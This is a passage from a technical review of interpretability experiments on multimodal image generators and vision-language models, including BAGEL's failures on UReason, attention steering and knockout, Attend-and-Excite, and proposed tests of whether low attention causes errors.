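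They then generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. They swapped the outputs of the highest-ranked components from one run into the other at every denoising step. As a comparison, they ranked the components with a vision-language model that looked at the unfinished picture instead. The table gives the share of swaps that changed the attribute to the other run's value, averaged over five attributes:

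| Components chosen by | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Vision-language model | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Reader of hidden states | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

Some increase from left to right is inevitable, because swapping every component would reproduce the other picture. The comparison with chance therefore matters more, and it shows that swapping 32 components, about 2% of the total, has a large effect. But the effect may not be specific to the attribute. The feed-forward step of the first block ranked high for every attribute, and swapping it could change many things about a picture. The paired prompts differed in only one attribute, so the experiment was unlikely to detect such changes.

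An AI model judged these pictures too, and Yamamoto and colleagues did not check its verdicts against human judgments. Their prompts also stated each attribute in words. For a prompt like "draw a chair in this color", a useful next test would be to swap components between a run with a red reference image and a run with a green one, and check whether the chair's color changes while its shape and background stay the same.

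## Generated images that lose the instruction in a long context

The request "draw a chair in this color" has six words and one picture, but many requests come with far more context. A user may tell a story in which the thing to draw changes several times, and a unified model may write paragraphs of reasoning before it draws. The right instruction is then surrounded by text that mentions things that don't belong in the generated image.

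### The same prompt with and without its context

Yang and colleagues wrote 2,000 such requests for their benchmark, UReason. In one, a street vendor is about to put sour cream on a beef taco when the customer shouts "No dairy!", and the model has to draw the finished taco. Others ask for the apples left on a table after several moves, a word that a rule spells out, or what a piece of code would display. These instructions are context-dependent because the model has to work out the final state from the rest of the text.

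They tested eight unified models on 500 of the requests in three ways. First, the model drew directly from the request. Second, it reasoned in writing, finished with a refined prompt describing the picture, and drew with all of that text in its context. Third, the researchers deleted the request and the reasoning and left only the refined prompt. These are BAGEL's success rates, in percent:

| Task | Request only | Request, reasoning and refined prompt | Refined prompt only |
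|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10 | 30 | 58 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 14 | 51 |
| Layout | 3 | 15 | 58 |
| Attributes | 6 | 19 | 60 |
| Written text | 9 | 11 | 86 |
| All | 6.6 | 17.8 | 62.6 |

The last two columns use the same refined prompts, but BAGEL scored about 3.5 times as high when given only those prompts. Deleting the rest of the context raised the scores of all eight models, by 7.6 to 44.8 points.

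Wrong reasoning explains few of the failures, since the automatic judge found BAGEL's reasoning correct in 93.4% of cases. Length alone doesn't explain much either. Four copies of the refined prompt, which are about as long as a full reasoning trace, gave 60.4% accuracy, and eight copies gave 56.6%, a loss of 6 points. Changing the layout of the model's output shifted accuracy by less than a point, and putting empty reasoning markers before the refined prompt lowered BAGEL's accuracy by 1.6 points.

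Even with a clean context and the human-checked description, BAGEL reached only 69.6%. After reasoning, it had failed on 82.2% of the requests. Deleting the context lowered the failure rate by 44.8 points, and adding the checked description lowered it by another 7.0, leaving 30.4%. By this rough division, the context accounts for a little over half of the failures and poor drawing for more than a third. The shares might differ if the checked description were added before the context was deleted.

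BAGEL's drawing looks weak in another test. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, gave generators a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty box for the answer. BAGEL's text module could answer 83% of 450 sampled questions in words. But BAGEL wrote the right answer in the box for only 13.3% of the cards when the prompt stated the answer, and for 0.7% when the model had to reason first.

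Image editors depended just as heavily on an explicit prompt. Qwen-Image-2.1 got 86.0% of the cards right when another model rewrote the prompt, and none when Chu and colleagues deleted only the answer from the rewritten version. They also applied the text encoder's output step to the states that it passes to the generator. The first token of the right answer ranked in the top ten for 140 of 150 factual questions, but the generator wrote none of those answers. The information was at least partly readable from the states, but the generator didn't use it. This may explain why a refined prompt helps so much, because it states what the generator would otherwise have to infer.

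### Which text does the damage

The repeated prompt is a weak test of the effect of length, because every extra token restates the target. A harder test keeps one refined prompt and varies what comes before it. Yang and colleagues report 62.6% for the refined prompt alone, 21.0% when BAGEL's own reasoning preceded it, and 16.4% when the reasoning came from an unrelated request. They don't specify whether the original request stayed in the context. If it did, the 21.0% condition repeats the ordinary run, and the difference from that run's 17.8% is mostly chance. If it didn't, removing the request gained only about three points, and the reasoning causes most of the drop.

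The unrelated reasoning is the more informative condition. It can't have misled BAGEL about this particular taco, yet it did at least as much harm as the real reasoning. Perhaps any long text in front of the prompt would do the same. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, provide evidence against this. They kept BAGEL's starting noise and the user's prompt fixed and replaced only the text in the reasoning block. Their prompts came from WISE, a benchmark that describes an object without naming it, and a judge scored each picture from 0 to 2:

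| Text in the reasoning block | Average words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.87 |
| General photographic advice | 139 | 0.82 |
| BAGEL's own reasoning | 131 | 1.27 |
| One sentence from a separate language model | 30 | 1.24 |
| The benchmark's description of the object | 37 | 1.51 |
| That description, then BAGEL's elaboration | 132 | 1.37 |

The rows cover between 150 and 215 prompts, so small differences between them mean little. Photographic advice lowered the score by 0.05 points, about the margin of error. Adding BAGEL's own elaboration to a correct description lowered it by 0.13 points in a comparison on matching prompts. Both losses are small compared with the collapse on UReason.

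The most likely difference is what the extra text mentions. Photographic advice names nothing in particular to draw. UReason's stories, however, mention many objects that must not appear and counts that no longer apply, and a trace from an unrelated request names other objects. Putting photographic advice before UReason's refined prompts would show whether BAGEL tolerates long text that doesn't name things to draw.

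Reasoning can also help, but its benefit depends on what the model lacks. BAGEL's own reasoning added 0.61 to the score on prompts where it had failed without reasoning, but changed the score by −0.07, within the margin of error, where it had already drawn the object correctly. Xu and colleagues sorted the prompts by one starting noise and measured the gain on another, which limits the risk that the groups differ by luck. In *Thinking in Pictures (2026)*, reasoning raised BAGEL's score from 33.6 to 39.7 out of 100. One round of reflecting on its own picture gave 36.0, and a second gave 29.4. The longer history may have caused the drop, though a second revision can also spoil a good picture.

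A generator with a separate text encoder can lose part of a long instruction simply because the encoder cuts it off. Xu and colleagues had a language model write plans for SDXL, whose encoder reads at most 77 tokens. When they shortened the plans to that limit, 272 of 286 images were byte-for-byte identical to those made from the full plans. Here the cause is certain, because the generator never received the rest of the plan.

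### What the attention weights show

Yang and colleagues call their explanation contextual interference: the request and the reasoning compete with the refined prompt for influence over the picture. Their evidence includes the attention weights that BAGEL's image tokens gave to each group of text tokens while drawing, averaged over heads, denoising steps and the tokens in the group. All values are multiplied by 10,000:

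| Text | Layers 1–7 | Layers 8–14 | Layers 15–21 | Layers 22–28 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 3.98 | 3.11 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.85 |
| Reasoning | 5.50 | 4.22 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2.56 |
| Refined prompt | 9.79 | 8.24 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 4.85 |

The paper stresses that the reasoning gets more than half as much attention as the refined prompt, which is true in the first 14 layers and on average across all layers. In the last 14 layers, the reasoning gets less than 40% as much, and all the text together gets very little attention.

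These values are means per token, and ranking by total instead reverses the order. A full trace is about four times as long as the refined prompt and includes it, so the reasoning is about three times as long as the prompt. Multiplying each mean by relative length gives a total of about $3\times2.56\approx7.7$ for the reasoning, compared with 4.85 for the refined prompt. Someone could cite the means to argue that BAGEL concentrates on the right text, or the totals to argue that other text outweighs it.

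Neither number shows why the pictures are wrong. The reasoning usually contains the correct answer as well as the distractions, so attention to it could help. The averages also combine correct and incorrect pictures. If attention to the reasoning causes the failures, it should be higher for the incorrect pictures. BAGEL drew a correct picture for about 89 of the 500 requests, so a comparison is possible, but the result would only be a correlation.

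A second piece of evidence comes from specific errors. BAGEL correctly reasoned that the taco should have no sour cream but then drew it with cream. The DAAM map for the word "cream" in the reasoning highlighted the area where the cream appeared. The researchers selected that area by hand and found that this occurrence of "cream" was among the ten text tokens the area attended to most. They found the same pattern for a carrot and a pair of sunglasses that should have been absent.

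The maps are consistent with the idea that naming an object can make it appear in the picture even when the sentence rules it out. But the picture may have shaped the map, as with the building blocks missing from FLUX's playroom, and the cream may have come from BAGEL's learned association between tacos and cream. The researchers also chose pictures in which the unwanted object had appeared. Blocking the image tokens from attending to those few occurrences of "cream" and generating the same taco from the same noise would be a stronger test.

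### What deleting the context shows

Deleting the earlier text is an intervention, so it is much better evidence than the attention weights. With the refined prompt held fixed, the deletion shows that the earlier text causes a large share of BAGEL's failures on UReason, but not how it does so.

The earlier text can influence the image by two routes. The image tokens can attend directly to the request and the reasoning, and the refined prompt's tokens can act as relay tokens for that text. The refined prompt has the same words in both conditions, but its hidden states differ. Deleting the earlier text closes both routes, while the explanation based on attention weights concerns only the direct one.

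### A proposed test of the two routes

The following experiment is a proposal, not a published result. It keeps the whole context in place and closes each route separately.

To close the direct route, a researcher would use attention knockout to block the image tokens from the request and the reasoning, at every layer and denoising step. The refined prompt would keep the hidden states it had in the full context. To close the indirect route, the researcher would run the refined prompt through BAGEL alone, save its keys and values at every layer, and substitute them in the full run. The image tokens could still read everything. Two of the four combinations are already known, at least approximately:

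| | Image tokens can read the context | Image tokens can't read it |
|---|---|---|
| Refined prompt processed after the context | 17.8% | Unknown |
| Refined prompt processed alone | Unknown | Should be near 62.6% |

The bottom right cell is a check on the method. If its accuracy is far below 62.6%, the intervention has disturbed the model, perhaps because the refined prompt sits at a different position in the sequence. All runs should use the same starting noise and guidance settings, and the model should still be able to attend to the markers between segments, because they may be attention sinks.

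For the unknown cells, the useful number is the share of the loss that closing one route recovers:

$$R=\frac{A-17.8}{62.6-17.8}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy in that cell. An accuracy of 50%, for example, would mean that the route accounts for about 72% of the loss. A further run should block the image tokens from the refined prompt alone, to check whether the prompt has any influence when the context is present. The results bear on the four places of failure as follows:

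| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Processing the refined prompt alone is enough | Its states did not encode the target cleanly, although its words were right |
| Blocking the refined prompt hardly changes the pictures | The target was not reaching the image tokens |
| Blocking the context is enough | The target was available to the image tokens, but other text outweighed it |
| Pictures stay wrong with both routes closed | BAGEL can't draw the target well, or the refined prompt is wrong |

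If the two changes remove the interference only when made together, either route can carry it alone. If each change removes it alone, the interference needs both routes. The causes can also vary from picture to picture, so the researcher should count the requests each change repairs and those it spoils, as well as reporting the average.

As in any knockout, the remaining attention weights would rise, so an improvement could come from this increase instead of the missing text. If the request has 118 tokens, the reasoning 210 and the refined prompt 70, the blocked text receives about 16% of the attention in the first seven layers, and the remaining weights rise by about a fifth. Setting the blocked weights to zero after the softmax would remove the text without raising the other weights, and comparing the two versions would show how much the increase matters. The researcher could also block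 an equally long stretch of photographic advice to control for the disturbance itself.

If the cut works, blocking the request and the reasoning separately would show which one matters more. The attention table suggests trying the cut in layers 1–14 first, though low weights in the later layers don't prove that the text has no effect there.

Parts of this design already exist. Ge and colleagues used knockout inside an image generator, but to trace a colour from a reference picture. For text answers, *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) blocked vision-language models from reading their earlier reasoning when it competed with the current image. Qwen3-VL's answers then used the image 15 to 22 percentage points more often.

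The closest related model in image generation, described in *Unify-Agent* (Chen, Shou and colleagues, 2026), searches the web for facts and pictures, writes a new description, and then draws the image. Its image tokens can attend only to the description and the reference pictures, because the designers consider the reasoning history noisy. The model is built on BAGEL and scored more than 22 points higher than BAGEL on the paper's test of rare characters and places. The searching and additional training also contributed to that gain, so it doesn't isolate the restriction's effect. If the description keeps the hidden states it had when the model wrote it, information from the reasoning history can still reach the image tokens through those states.

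### Stories with many pictures

Earlier pictures can do more harm than earlier text. In *How Long Can Unified Multimodal Models Generate Images Reliably?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), BAGEL illustrated stories with 40 pictures each. The quality collapsed after 20 to 25 pictures at all three resolutions tested. At about 150,000 tokens of context, a sequence of 17 large pictures still looked good while a sequence of 30 smaller ones had broken down, so the number of tokens alone did not cause the collapse.

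After 120,000 tokens of text, BAGEL drew blurry, generic pictures. After a history of about the same length containing 22 pictures, it drew distorted ones with speckles and artifacts. The proposed explanation is that each old picture adds thousands of keys, a few of which match the current queries by chance, and the softmax then gives those patches a large weight. Scores for old pictures did have more extreme values than scores for old text.

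The attention share of the one relevant picture fell from about 50% to 4% as the number of irrelevant pictures grew. A model that gave every picture an equal share would show the same fall between two pictures and 25. The result suggests that BAGEL fails to favour the relevant picture, which is different from an accidental match capturing its attention.

The researchers then removed most of the history before each new picture, and scored the results with HPS v3, a model that estimates human preferences:

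| History that BAGEL could read | HPS v3 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 3.17 |
| The first picture and the last four | 4.49 |
| The pictures people judged most relevant | 5.12 |
| The pictures whose text best matched the new text | 1.71 |
| Four pictures chosen by image scores at layer 1 | 3.16 |
| A few turns chosen by text scores early and image scores late | 7.57 |

This experiment intervenes on the history, and the last row shows that removing the right part of it prevents most of the collapse. The number of pictures can't be the whole cause, because two of the selections removed just as much of the history and did no better than keeping everything. Which pictures remain also matters, and selecting them by the model's own scores, taken from suitable layers, worked better than having people select them.

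Accumulated errors could explain part of this. BAGEL generated the earlier images itself, so flaws in one could carry over into the next, and a window of the most recent images would keep the most flawed ones. Giving BAGEL a history of clean images would test this. If quality still collapsed at the same point, the cause would be the history's size or content, as the researchers believe.

### Several reference pictures and several edits

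When a request combines many reference pictures, generators fail in a different way, by mixing up which property belongs to which object. *Images in Sentences* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the distance between the words and the pictures, since generators usually receive all the pictures first and then text such as "the dog in image 1". The researchers trained a version of BAGEL, called INSET, to accept each picture inside the sentence, next to the word it illustrates. They compared it with a version trained on the same data with all the pictures first. INSET scored 0.93 for matching the pictures and 0.75 for following the text, while the pictures-first version scored 0.86 and 0.66. With five pictures, the gap in matching them grew to 0.94 against 0.82.

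The comparison shows that the format matters, but distance may not be the reason, because the sentence format also removes the need to look up "image 1". Testing numbered pictures at varying distances from the text would separate the effects of these two changes.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *StructGen* that the failure instead comes from long descriptions, such as "the green and white patterned shirt from image 2", which are wordy and ambiguous. Their model, also based on BAGEL, labels each reference with a short identifier and uses the identifiers in the instruction. When they trained it on the same data with ordinary descriptions, facial similarity to the references fell from 0.65 to 0.51 for one person and from 0.38 to 0.30 for several. Again, this comparison measures how much a format helps. Facial similarity is also an odd test of ambiguity, since it can't show whether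 the model gave the right shirt to the right person.

The two explanations are hard to reconcile. StructGen keeps all the references ahead of the instruction, so it improved without shortening the distance that INSET identifies as the cause. Both formats put a word or label right beside each picture, which could be why both help. Activation patching could test this. If the labels link the pictures to the instruction, swapping the hidden states of two labels should swap the people or objects in the generated image. Other work, covered in the next section, tries to fix mix-ups between references by rebalancing attention among them.

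Editing models have similar trouble when one request contains many changes. *MSRAMIE* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a shortage of training examples with several instructions. Its system leaves the editing model unchanged and uses a language model to split the request into steps, check each result against a list of questions, and return to an earlier version when an edit turns out badly. On complex requests, the system improved instruction following by over 15% and more than doubled the chance of completing every change.

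These gains can't confirm the shortage of training data, because the system adds none. A model that understands the whole request but gets only some of the changes right on each attempt could produce the same gains, since the system makes many attempts and keeps the best. The system also chooses the best attempt using the same kind of question-based score that the researchers use to evaluate it, which favours it further. To measure what splitting the request contributes, a researcher would have to give the editing model the full request equally often and let the same checker choose among the results.

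## What it shows when changing attention repairs the output

Suppose a generator leaves the frog out of "a cat and a frog", and the attention map for "frog" is faint. A researcher can raise the attention to "frog" and check whether a frog appears. If it does, low attention looks like the cause of the error. This is the best argument for diagnosing errors from attention, because it relies on an intervention, not just on reading the map. Several methods repair outputs this way, but a repair can work even when the original attention was normal.

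### Attend-and-Excite

Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, worked with Stable Diffusion, which often omits one of two requested subjects. Their method intervenes during the first 25 of 50 denoising steps. At each of these steps it does the following:

1. Run the model on the current latent $z$, the compressed noisy picture, and average its 16×16 cross-attention maps over layers and heads.
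2. Drop the marker that opens the text, which always draws high attention, and rescale the remaining weights with a softmax.
3. Blur the map of each subject slightly and find its largest value.
4. Take the subject whose largest value is lowest, and shift the latent in the direction that raises it.

In symbols,

$$\mathcal{L}=\max_{s}\Big(1-\max_{i}A_i^{s}\Big),\qquad z'=z-\alpha\,\nabla_z\mathcal{L}$$

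where $A_i^s$ is the attention that patch $i$ gives to subject $s$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If the largest values are 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "frog", the losses are 0.3 and 0.8, so the update works on the frog. At steps 0, 10 and 20, the method repeats the update, up to 20 times, until every subject reaches 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively.

The repair works well. When 65 people chose among sets of pictures that four methods made from prompts with two animals, they picked Attend-and-Excite's 90.7% of the time and plain Stable Diffusion's 2.3% of the time.

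Chefer and colleagues nevertheless call the original maps "misleading and inaccurate", because the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions when the frog was missing. They consider the repaired maps a faithful explanation because each one covers its own animal. That coverage shows only that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful, and the method had just optimised those maps.

High attention to a word also did not guarantee that its subject would appear. Without the blurring step, the attention map for "crown" reached a very high value on a small spot of a rabbit's head, but no full crown appeared.

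The method also changes the attention weights only indirectly, by changing the latent from which the model computes both the weights and the picture. A different latent can bring back the frog for reasons that have little to do with attention, just as a different starting noise can. So Attend-and-Excite might restore the building blocks missing from the *Diffusion Probe* picture even if the diffuse map didn't cause the omission.

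Chefer and colleagues also tried a more direct change, using Prompt-to-Prompt to multiply a word's existing attention weights, but this often failed to bring back the missing subject. They explain that the subject has no place in the picture, so there is nothing to amplify. This result is evidence against the simple diagnosis that the frog is missing only because the word's weights are too small.

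Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023), in *A-STAR*, used the same kind of map but reached a different diagnosis. They found that two subjects often had high attention in the same region, and that a subject's attention could be high at first and then fade. Their method reduces the overlap and preserves the early attention, and it also brought back missing subjects. Both diagnoses may be partly right, but a successful repair isn't enough to establish either one, because repairs based on different diagnoses both worked.

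### How a boost can repair another fault

More attention to a token can make up for weak content or a strong competitor. Take the blue banana again, with made-up numbers. In a successful run, the model gives the banana a weight of 0.2, and each unit of weight adds 5 to the score of "blue". The total is 1.0, which beats a score of 0.8 for "yellow". Three other runs fail:

| Fault | Weight | Effect per unit of weight | "Blue" | "Yellow" | "Blue" at a weight of 0.3 |
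|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little attention | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Colour weakly encoded | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Strong association with yellow | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Raising the weight to 0.3 repairs all three, although attention was low in only one. (The example ignores the fall in the other weights.) The repair shows that changing attention changes the answer, but not that too little attention caused the error. The same holds for the steering vectors that corrected some answers about bananas.

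### Whether attention was low to begin with

The simplest check is to compare attention in failed and successful runs before changing anything. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) criticises methods that aim to reduce hallucination for skipping this check. They are based on the assumption that the model attends too little to the image, but this is never measured, and any improvement is then taken as confirmation.

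Two measurements on LLaVA-1.5-7B did not find that the model attended less to the image when it hallucinated. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) had the model describe 500 photographs and compared the words for real objects with those for invented ones. In layers 20–27, where attention to the image was highest, the amount of attention was comparable for both groups of words. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) compared 1,000 faithful outputs with 1,000 hallucinated ones and found no significant reduction in total attention to the image. Both results concern the amount of attention, so the model could still have attended to the wrong part of the image.

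The improvement may not come from the increased attention. PAI, an earlier method, raises attention to the image and then applies contrastive decoding, which compares the word scores of two runs to favour words that depend on the image. *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026) tested the parts separately on POPE and reports that scaling up attention alone did not reliably reduce hallucination and could make it worse.

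### Boosting the right place and the wrong place

If any disturbance of the same size would repair the answer, the location of the boost doesn't matter, and the attention map that suggested that location was uninformative. *InCue* (Wu, Yu and Latecki, 2026) tests this unusually thoroughly. The method builds a target over the image by multiplying the model's text-to-image attention by a map of how strongly the model's uncertainty about the answer reacts to each image token. It then adds a small learned offset to the image tokens so that attention moves towards the target, usually over six steps.

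They tested it mainly on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photographs. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with at most 576 image tokens:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.3% |
| InCue, with one fixed setting | 64.4% |
| Attention steered to the true location | 66.0–66.5% |
| Attention steered to shuffled positions | 60.7–61.8% |

Steering towards shuffled positions barely changed accuracy, so the gain depends on the location rather than on general disturbance. InCue's gain here is only six questions, but it improved the average accuracy of all four models tested. The offset changes the content of the image tokens as well as the attention to them, so InCue is an imperfect test of attention. In a cleaner experiment, Wu and colleagues raised only the attention scores of the true region and left the tokens unchanged. This added 2.6 to 6.3 points, depending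 on the number of image tokens.

Attention is therefore a real lever in these models, but it leaves most errors in place. With 2,048 image tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 60 of the 191 questions wrongly. Steering attention to the true location for six steps reduced this to about 49. Some of the remaining errors might yield to a stronger push, but Wu and colleagues describe three kinds of failure in which attention reached the target and the answer stayed wrong:

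- The object was so small that the image tokens had already lost the detail.
- A learned association won, as when the model assumed that a fire hydrant was red or a tablecloth white.
- The model was confident in a wrong answer. The margin, which is the score of the right option minus that of the best wrong one, rose by as much as 2.09 without becoming positive.

These correspond to cases where the model never encoded the colour, where something else outweighed it, and where the correct answer scored too far below the model's answer for this change in attention to fix the output.

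Changing attention raised InternVL3-8B's score on V* by 8.9 points overall and by 23.4 points on the third of the questions where the model had been least confident. Wu and colleagues explain that the model's top two options were close on those questions, so a moderate change could reverse their order. A successful repair may therefore show that the model was close to the right answer, whatever caused the error. Sorting the questions by how much attention the object received before the change would test more directly whether low attention caused the errors.

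The choice of attention heads needs a similar control. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, found 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B whose attention follows the comic strip panel that the model is describing. Forcing these heads to attend to a chosen panel made the answer describe that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. The same change to randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

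Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested such heads on a different task, multiple-choice questions about four photographs in a grid. They steered each set of heads towards the right photograph and then towards a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. None of their 12 sets, including those found by the Gaze Heads recipe, did better than random sets from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one random set is weak evidence.

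They also blocked each set from attending to the image. Blocking the heads found by the Gaze Heads recipe had almost no effect on another multiple-choice test, while blocking two sets found from the attention of the question's words lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12. Steering a head can therefore change the output even when the model doesn't need that head. This result doesn't overturn the comic-strip finding, because the tasks differ and Kadir and Sonntag used a bias so strong that it dictates where the heads attend. A small trial with weaker steering suggested that some of the sets they found stand out from random ones.

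### How much to boost

Varying the size of the boost gives more information than a single setting. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MICON-Bench*, did this for unified models that combine two or three reference pictures. They observed that the models sometimes attend to irrelevant parts of the references, such as the wrong person. Their method, Dynamic Attention Rebalancing, takes a sample of 64 noise tokens, adds up their attention to each reference token, and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the key of each reference token by

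$$w_k=\begin{cases}1+\gamma & \text{if the total is at least }0.7\\ 1-\gamma & \text{if it is at most }0.3\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma=0.15$, the average score of BAGEL rose from 73.55 to 76.31 out of 100, and that of another model, OmniGen2, from 67.83 to 69.21. People who checked 120 of the cases also rated the rebalanced BAGEL about three points higher. These are BAGEL's scores on three of the six tasks at different strengths:

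| $\gamma$ | Subject, style and background from three pictures | Moving an item between subjects | New foreground on an old background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.84 | 52.40 | 64.64 |
| 0.05 | 92.24 | 56.07 | 59.29 |
| 0.15 | 90.76 | 56.06 | 71.24 |
| 0.35 | 37.84 | 23.76 | 65.14 |
| 0.55 | 0.67 | 8.39 | 22.77 |

The best strength differs between tasks, and the background task gets worse before it gets better. A simple shortage of attention should produce a smoother curve, although chance may explain part of the dip. Wu, Liu and colleagues chose the strength on the same benchmark they report, which favours their method.

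The rule strengthens whatever already has the most attention, so it can't redirect a model that attends mainly to the wrong person. The researchers acknowledge that it may amplify incorrect signals. It may also weaken attention to a token it is meant to strengthen, because multiplying a key by 1.15 makes a negative score more negative. The paper reports no run with randomly chosen tokens, so some of the gain could come from sharpening attention in general.

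An average can also hide opposite effects. *SAVAA* (2026) tracked individual hallucinated words while raising attention to the image by the same factor everywhere. Some hallucinated words disappeared, others disappeared only with a stronger boost, and new ones appeared.

A dose test becomes useful for diagnosis when the researcher compares the attention weight needed to repair the output with the weight in successful runs. In the banana example, the successful run had a weight of 0.2. The run with too little attention needs just over 0.16 to answer "blue", which is within the normal range. The run with a weakly encoded colour needs about 0.27, and the one with the strong association 0.24. A repair that works only above the normal level is probably compensating for another fault.

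### Testing whether the attention change matters

In *Inline Critic Steers Image Editing*, Kang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) went further than most by removing their intervention and measuring the difference. They kept Qwen-Image-Edit fixed and added one learned token, the critic. They first trained it to predict where the model's picture would be wrong, while preventing the other tokens from attending to it. They then let the other tokens attend to it and trained it to reduce the errors. On RISEBench, a test of edits that require reasoning, the success rate rose from 9.2% to 18.6%.

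Much of the benefit may not depend on criticism. In a control experiment with a smaller training run, the editor scored 4.171 on another benchmark by itself, 4.214 with an ordinary learned token, and 4.252 with the critic. The ordinary token therefore accounted for about half of the gain.

To find out how the critic works, Kang and colleagues compared its map of predicted errors with three other maps, using 600 examples. The critic's map had a median rank correlation of 0.542 with the change in attention from layer 36 to layer 37, and 0.641 with the change in the model's error between layers 36 and 42. Neither comparison includes a run without the critic, and difficult regions might change more even without it.

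The third comparison does include one. The researchers hid the critic from the other tokens and measured how much this altered the change in error between the same layers. The result had a correlation of 0.309 with the critic's map, which they reasonably interpret as evidence that the critic has a causal role. But the test measures the critic's effect on the error, not the effect of the changed attention. It also ignores direction, so a region where the critic made the picture worse counts as much as one where it helped. The critic adds its own content to the tokens that attend to it, and this could account for the improvement even if attention among the other tokens had stayed the same. A researcher could separate these effects by keeping the critic's contribution and holding all other attention at its values from the run without the critic.

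### Restoring the attention of a successful run

The most direct test of the low-attention explanation would copy only the attention weights from a successful run into a failed one. The failed run would keep its own value vectors, so the patch would change only how much each token contributes. In the banana example, the patch sets the weight to 0.2 in every failed run. The run with too little attention then reaches 1.0 for "blue" and recovers. The other two stay wrong because their weights were already normal.

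Suppose the image generator FLUX.2 draws a red chair from a red reference but a brown chair from a green one, with the same starting noise and prompt. A researcher could copy the attention weights from the red run into the green run at every layer and denoising step. If the chair turns green, the attention pattern was at fault. If it stays brown, the fault more likely lies in the information the tokens carry or in other information that competes with it. If the pattern is the cause, copying the green run's attention weights into the red run should spoil the red chair.

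The copied weights would usually point to the wrong patches if the two runs used different noise. The researcher should also copy weights from another successful run with a different reference colour, to check that the result doesn't depend on one donor. Even a successful transfer wouldn't explain why the attention differed, since the model computes attention weights from hidden states, and an earlier fault in those states could have produced the bad pattern.
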